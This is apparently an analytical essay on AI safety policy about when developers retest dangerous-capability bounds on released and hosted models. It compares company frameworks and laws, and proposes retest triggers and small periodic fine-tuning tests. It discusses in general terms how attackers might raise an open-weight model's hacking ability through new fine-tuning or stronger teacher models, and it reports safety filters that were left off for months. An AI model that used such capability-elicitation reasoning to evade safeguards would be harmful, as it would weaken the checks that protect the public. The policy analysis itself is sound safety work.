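A safety margin protects an upper-bound claim only until better methods have used it up. The developer has to finish the next test, and act on the result, before then. Let Δ be the time between tests, τ the time a test takes and ρ the time the developer needs to respond. The claim stays covered only if

Δ + τ + ρ ≤ the life of the margin.

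By the earlier calculation, a sixfold margin lasts a little over nine months if methods improve tenfold a year. A developer that tests every six months, spends six weeks on each test and needs two months to add safeguards would have them in place a few days after the margin ran out. If methods improve only threefold a year, the same developer would have about ten months to spare.

### From fixed intervals to judgment

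In its first policy on catastrophic risks, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to testing its models every three months and at every fourfold increase in effective compute. It also wanted a sixfold buffer below each threshold. If a model was a factor of six below a threshold at one test and its effective compute grew fourfold before the next, it would still be a factor of 1.5 below the threshold.

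According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six months of accumulated post-training improvements in October 2024. It said the shorter interval had led its teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. It also dropped the sixfold buffer, saying the science of evaluations could not yet support a precise figure.

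On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) reviews that first year. One round of tests finished three days late because the teams were still refining their elicitation. Some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or choosing the best of several attempts. In one field the tests were not designed to establish the buffer, and the company relied on rough predictions instead. Anthropic thought the resulting risk was small. The missing techniques matter far more than the delay, because an outsider could have used them on the day of the test.

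Since February 2026, Anthropic has published periodic Risk Reports instead. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest on 2 December. Under this version, Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly deployed as of a date no more than 30 days before publication.

Google started with similar numbers. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, it aimed to test its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The buffer was the same size as the interval, so the tests were supposed to raise an alarm while a model was still that far from a threshold.

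Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, drops both numbers. Google now fully assesses a new model before first releasing it outside the company. It assesses a later version only if that version is materially more capable and the gain could undermine the case for its safety. Google still keeps a buffer by setting "alert thresholds" slightly below the real ones, to allow for progress before the next assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may lower the alert thresholds or test more often, but it does not say how much faster progress would have to be.

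OpenAI sets no interval either. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what people may later get out of a model. The company commits to watching for new elicitation techniques and reassessing its evaluations "as needed". A critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that tests do give lower bounds, but that the whole point is to obtain an upper one. The objection is fair, because a developer with only a lower bound needs a further argument before it can call a model safe, and a promise to reassess "as needed" does not supply one.

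That framework may not last much longer. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023 according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was still applying the existing version in September.

The fixed numbers rested on little evidence, and the companies had some good reasons to give them up. But Anthropic could report that it was three days late only because its policy contained a deadline. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether an "as needed" retest is overdue.

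### The newest model and the ones already out

These rules mostly concern models that a company is still developing. Google checks for a change in capability when it finishes a post-training run. OpenAI's framework covers new and updated deployments. Between Risk Reports, Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it deploys a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. None of these rules requires a company to retest an old model when someone else finds a better way to train it.

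OpenAI brings an existing model back into scope if it releases the model's weights or lets customers fine-tune it. But models that OpenAI itself fine-tunes or distils from one already judged to be below High ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. This default is sensible for small updates, but it relies on the earlier judgement, which new fine-tuning techniques give reason to doubt.

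Anthropic's reports have the widest scope because they cover all its public models. The policy requires evidence about each model's capabilities, but it lets the company analyse similar models together and does not require a new fine-tuning test for each. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the chapter on misaligned AI is dozens of pages long, and about one page covers models other than Mythos 5 and a model called Model 2. That may be enough for misalignment, where a weaker model can usually do less damage, but it would be too little for an upper-bound claim about weights that other people can retrain.

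For some years, developers had a reason not to retest old models. If the newest and most capable model was below a threshold, the older ones presumably were too. This reasoning fails once the newest model crosses the threshold and depends on safeguards. OpenAI has passed that point in cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it judged its new model Astra to be at Critical, the level above High. Tests of Astra therefore can't support the claim about gpt-oss-120b's hacking ability, which still depends on evidence from August 2025.

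### What the law requires after release

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a duty to reassess old models. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In its report on a model, a signatory has to state the conditions under which its safety justification would no longer hold. It has to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The code's examples include better evaluation methods and developments that make earlier tests less valid. A new fine-tuning technique could qualify, even if the developer has changed nothing.

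The code also sets a six-month deadline for updates, but only for a company's most capable models on the market. A company can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not changed since the last update. A developer could argue that released weights never change, so the deadline never applies to models whose weights have been released. A regulator could answer that a model's capabilities include whatever people can now train it to do.

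One company's *Safety Security Framework* (2025) uses much the same terms as the code. It defines points during development and deployment at which the company runs a light or full evaluation.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. They must also publish a report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, but the law sets no date for retesting an unmodified one. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. The law defines most such incidents by harm that has already occurred, so a laboratory finding that someone could now train an old model past a threshold would not normally count.

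New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could usefully ask what evidence still supports an old claim, though auditing a company is different from retraining its models.

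The size limits in these laws may matter more than the duties. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the code's safety rules apply to models in that category. SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶. OpenAI used 2.1 million processor-hours on H100s to train gpt-oss-120b, and an H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format most common in training. Even at full speed, the total would be about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Gpt-oss-120b, the model with the best-documented fine-tuning bound, therefore probably falls below both limits, although the European Commission can designate smaller models as posing systemic risk.

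### Calendars and triggers

Compliance with a fixed testing schedule is easy to check, but the schedule doesn't account for what happens between tests. If a developer had used reinforcement learning to set an upper bound on Qwen2.5-32B in December 2024 and scheduled the next test for June 2025, DeepSeek's distillation would have made the bound wrong for about five months before the retest.

A trigger starts a retest when something happens that is likely to have raised the ceiling. The numbers in these rules are only illustrations:

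| Event | Possible rule for a retest | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A new training method | Someone shows that it raises the score of fixed weights by more than half the safety margin | Early results can be modest. GRPO added only about 5 points in the work that introduced it |
| A stronger teacher | A newly released model beats the test's teacher by 10 points on the proxy tasks | A hosted teacher may refuse to write the data |
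| An outside result | Someone gets a higher score from the same weights than the developer did | People run and score the same test differently |
| A fall in cost | Reaching the developer's best score costs half as much as before | Somebody has to keep measuring the cost |

For gpt-oss-120b, the second event has almost certainly happened. OpenAI used a precursor of o3 to write the hacking demonstrations, and Astra is far more capable. Astra's safeguards may prevent outsiders from getting such demonstrations, but OpenAI can get them. If OpenAI repeated the 2025 test with Astra as the teacher, it would learn roughly what attackers could do once an open-weight model with abilities similar to Astra's appears. A developer that has both an old open-weight model and a much newer hosted one can use this method to make such estimates months or years in advance.

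Triggers can miss reasons to retest. A government or criminal group may find a better method and keep it secret. Ten small improvements can add up to a large one even if none of them meets the trigger on its own. The developer also has little incentive to notice that its own claim needs retesting. A fixed date partly guards against all three problems, so it is safer to retest after a trigger or after a set number of months, whichever comes first. Anthropic's 2024 policy had this form, with effective compute as the trigger and six months as the limit.

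### Safety cases that change after release

A developer also has to know which part of its argument a trigger affects. Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues (2024) propose a system for this in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*. They note that developers in other industries typically write a safety case before deployment and rarely need to update it. Revising one by hand is slow and expensive, which is a problem when a model's capabilities and surroundings keep changing.

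Cârlan and colleagues adapt two tools from the self-driving car industry. One is a safety argument written in a form that software can check against the current state of the system. The other is the safety performance indicator, a measurement attached to a particular claim, with a limit beyond which the claim is in doubt. When the measurement passes the limit, the software flags the claim and people decide what to do. They demonstrate their method on the cyber inability template by Goemans and colleagues.

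A fine-tuning bound could use such indicators too. Suppose one premise is "no teacher available to this attacker solves more than half of the proxy tasks". The indicator would be the score of the best downloadable model. If a new downloadable model solves 58%, the premise is false. The developer loses its support for the claim about the attacker's data, for the measured ceiling, and for the conclusion that its own model is below the threshold. The conclusion might still be true, but the developer would need a new test before relying on it.

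The system can't repair a bad argument, and Cârlan and colleagues stress that the original reasoning still has to be right. It also tracks only what somebody thought to measure. A new kind of technique could raise the limit of what a model can do without affecting an indicator based on teacher models or the price of processors.

### A small test that shows when a large one is due

A small fine-tuning test, repeated regularly, would be sensitive to a wider range of techniques. It could work like this:

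1. The developer chooses a private set of proxy tasks, a budget of, say, 200 processor-hours and a fixed number of attempts per task.
2. At release, it fine-tunes the model within that budget, using the best recipe it knows, and records the score.
3. Every three months, it starts again from the released weights, with the best public recipe and teacher available by then. It also repeats the original recipe to make sure that nothing else in the setup has changed.
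4. If the new recipe beats the original by more than a set amount, the developer begins a full retest.

At the $2 per processor-hour used in earlier examples, each run would cost $400, so two runs every quarter would cost $3,200 a year. AI agents can already do part of the work.

The developer has to choose how large a gain should set off the alarm. With 200 tasks and a score of about 30%, the standard error is 3.2 points for each result and 4.6 points for the difference between two independent results. If the developer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm at each comparison, it should react to gains above 7.5 points. With 12 independent comparisons over three years, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46%.

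A limit of 12 points would cut the false-alarm rate to about 5%, but the test would then miss a real gain of 10 points about two times in three. With the lower limit, it would miss such a gain less than a third of the time. The lower limit is better because a missed gain leaves a false claim in place, while a false alarm leads to one unnecessary retest. Comparing results task by task would reduce the noise, but results from AI-run fine-tuning vary widely, so the developer may need several runs per quarter.

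The developer should use the released weights rather than a smaller, cheaper model from the same family, because *What Will Post-Training Fix?* suggests that gains on one base model are a poor guide to gains on another. The tasks also need to stay private. Although questions published after the release can't be in the original weights, a new teacher model may have been trained on them and can pass them into the training data it generates.

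A test with a small budget can miss improvements that take a lot of training to appear. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from 5.3 million attempts, and a 200-hour test might have shown little of its improvement. An alarm from a small test is a good reason to run the full test, but the lack of an alarm is not enough reason to postpone the full test past its scheduled date.

### Cost, delay and rushed work

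Anthropic's experience is the best argument against frequent full tests. Fine-tuning methods improve less between tests when testing is frequent, but testers in a hurry may miss more of what a model can already do.

Suppose the ceiling rises by one point a month, a rushed test misses 6 points and a careful one misses 2. Just before the next test, a developer that runs rushed tests every three months underestimates the ceiling by 3 + 6 = 9 points, and one that runs careful tests every six months underestimates it by 6 + 2 = 8. If the ceiling rises by two points a month, the errors become 12 points for rushed tests and 14 for careful ones. Anthropic's decision in 2024 to test less often was reasonable if progress was slow compared with the accuracy lost by rushing, but it published no figures that would show whether this was so. Small quarterly tests with a careful full test once or twice a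 year would avoid much of this trade-off.

The objection about delay is weaker for old models than for new ones, because retesting a model that is already public can't delay its launch. Retesting does take up the time of specialists who would otherwise be testing the next model. These specialists are scarce, and that is a better reason than the price of processors to retest only the few old models an attacker would be most likely to choose.

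A yearly retest of gpt-oss-120b would be a small burden compared with what companies have accepted when they thought a risk was serious. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models while it secured its research systems. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and it estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. These measures were all for new models.

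Another objection is that attackers could learn from a published retest which recipe works. To prevent this, a developer can announce that a claim has expired and give the details only to trusted evaluators and governments. Other researchers then can't check the result, which is a real loss, but most people who rely on the claim only need to know that it no longer holds.

### If a hosted model fails

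When a hosted model fails a retest, its developer can still restrict its use by closing the fine-tuning service, filtering requests, or limiting risky uses to customers whose identity it has checked. The developer can also withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with an update of GPT-4o. In Google's framework, monitoring after release can lead the company to revise a model's safety case and safeguards.

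Periodic reviews sometimes overturn an earlier verdict. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's August Risk Report downgraded a verdict from February. The filters had been off for 11 months. This safeguard failure is not evidence that a model's capability had grown, but a company that reviewed its models only before release would have had no regular occasion to correct its earlier verdict.

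A developer has only partial control over a hosted model. Anyone who has collected its outputs can keep using them to train another model after the developer restricts access. Someone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards, as Google notes, and is then in the same position as the user of an open-weight model. Anthropic accordingly recommends that developers of sufficiently capable models make a strong argument that neither use of their products nor theft of the weights will make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. A bound on a hosted model therefore needs a second part that covers anyone who steals the weights, because the developer can't end their access.

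### If the weights are already public

The developer of an open-weight model can take down its download page and ask other sites to do the same. This may put off casual users, but it does not remove existing copies. Under European law, the Commission can require a company to withdraw or recall a model, but the company cannot recall copies that other people have already downloaded.

A failed retest can still help people prepare. In cybersecurity, defenders can run the retrained model on their own software and fix the flaws it finds before attackers use them. Most countermeasures in biology take longer. Google makes a similar distinction when it explains how well developers should protect weights. It expects automated defence and social adaptation to offset some of the damage from a leaked hacking model, but it considers defences against some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats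 difficult to build. An early warning is therefore more useful in biology, but it is also harder to get because the tests resemble the real task less closely.

A failed retest can also change later releases. If a developer forecast that a sixfold margin would last until mid-2028, but the model crossed the threshold in early 2027, the developer should use a wider margin for its next model. The failure also casts doubt on other models' bounds if they rely on the same tests and assumptions. Retesting an old open-weight model is therefore most useful before the developer decides whether to publish the next one.

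A developer can make better use of retests if it hosts a model for a year before releasing the weights, because it can see how much outside methods improve similar models while it can still respond. OpenAI's framework already treats the release of an existing model's weights as a change that may require a new assessment. After that assessment and the release, a failed test can no longer keep the weights private.

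### Marginal and absolute risk

A developer whose old model fails a retest may reply that the failure hardly matters, because attackers can download a better model. This argument is about marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other models already pose. Absolute risk is the total danger from a model, regardless of which other models are available.

The reply is often correct, though incomplete. If three newer open-weight models are better at hacking than gpt-oss-120b, removing every copy of gpt-oss-120b would protect few people. Anthropic gives a related reason for considering competitors. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier.

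All three companies make room for the argument, under different conditions:

| Company | When it may rely on marginal risk | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | The change must not meaningfully increase overall risk. OpenAI must announce it and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's |
| Google | Similar models are publicly available with weaker protection | This is one of several factors in judging whether the risk is acceptable |
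| Anthropic | The risk from the whole industry is high | Anthropic must publish its comparison with competitors. If the argument plays a major role, its board and the trust that helps to oversee the company must approve |

OpenAI's condition about stronger safeguards makes sense for hosted models, but it offers little protection when both models are open-weight, because users can remove the safeguards from either.

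Judging a new model by how much it adds to existing ones can also make a failed retest of an old model help justify the next release. Suppose an old open-weight model scored 35% on a dangerous task at release and a new one scores 45%. Publishing the new model appears to add 10 points. If a retest then finds that current methods can bring the old model to 43%, the new release appears to add only 2. Part of the mistake is applying those methods only to the old model, since they might bring the new one to 53%. But even when both models are tested with the same methods, a higher score for the old model raises the baseline for every later comparison.

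Wallace and colleagues' warning about small steps follows from simple arithmetic. Let R₀ be the score of the best existing open-weight model, and suppose developers publish a new one whenever it adds no more than ε points. After n releases, the best score can be as high as

R₀ + nε.

If the first model scores 20 points below the threshold and each of the next ten releases adds 2 points, the last one reaches it. Each developer could truthfully say that its own release added little. New fine-tuning techniques make this worse because they can raise the scores of all these models after release, without any decision by their developers.

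A fixed baseline prevents the drift, and the companies already use one when they define their thresholds. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the help available from the tools of 2021. Google compares misuse with a world that has no generative AI, and Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as the reference point for novel weapons. With a fixed baseline, an old model that crosses the threshold still counts as crossing it, even if many newer models have too. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is limited. If other developers applied that rule to retests of their open-weight models, governments and defenders would learn about the growing danger even when no single release appeared to cause it.
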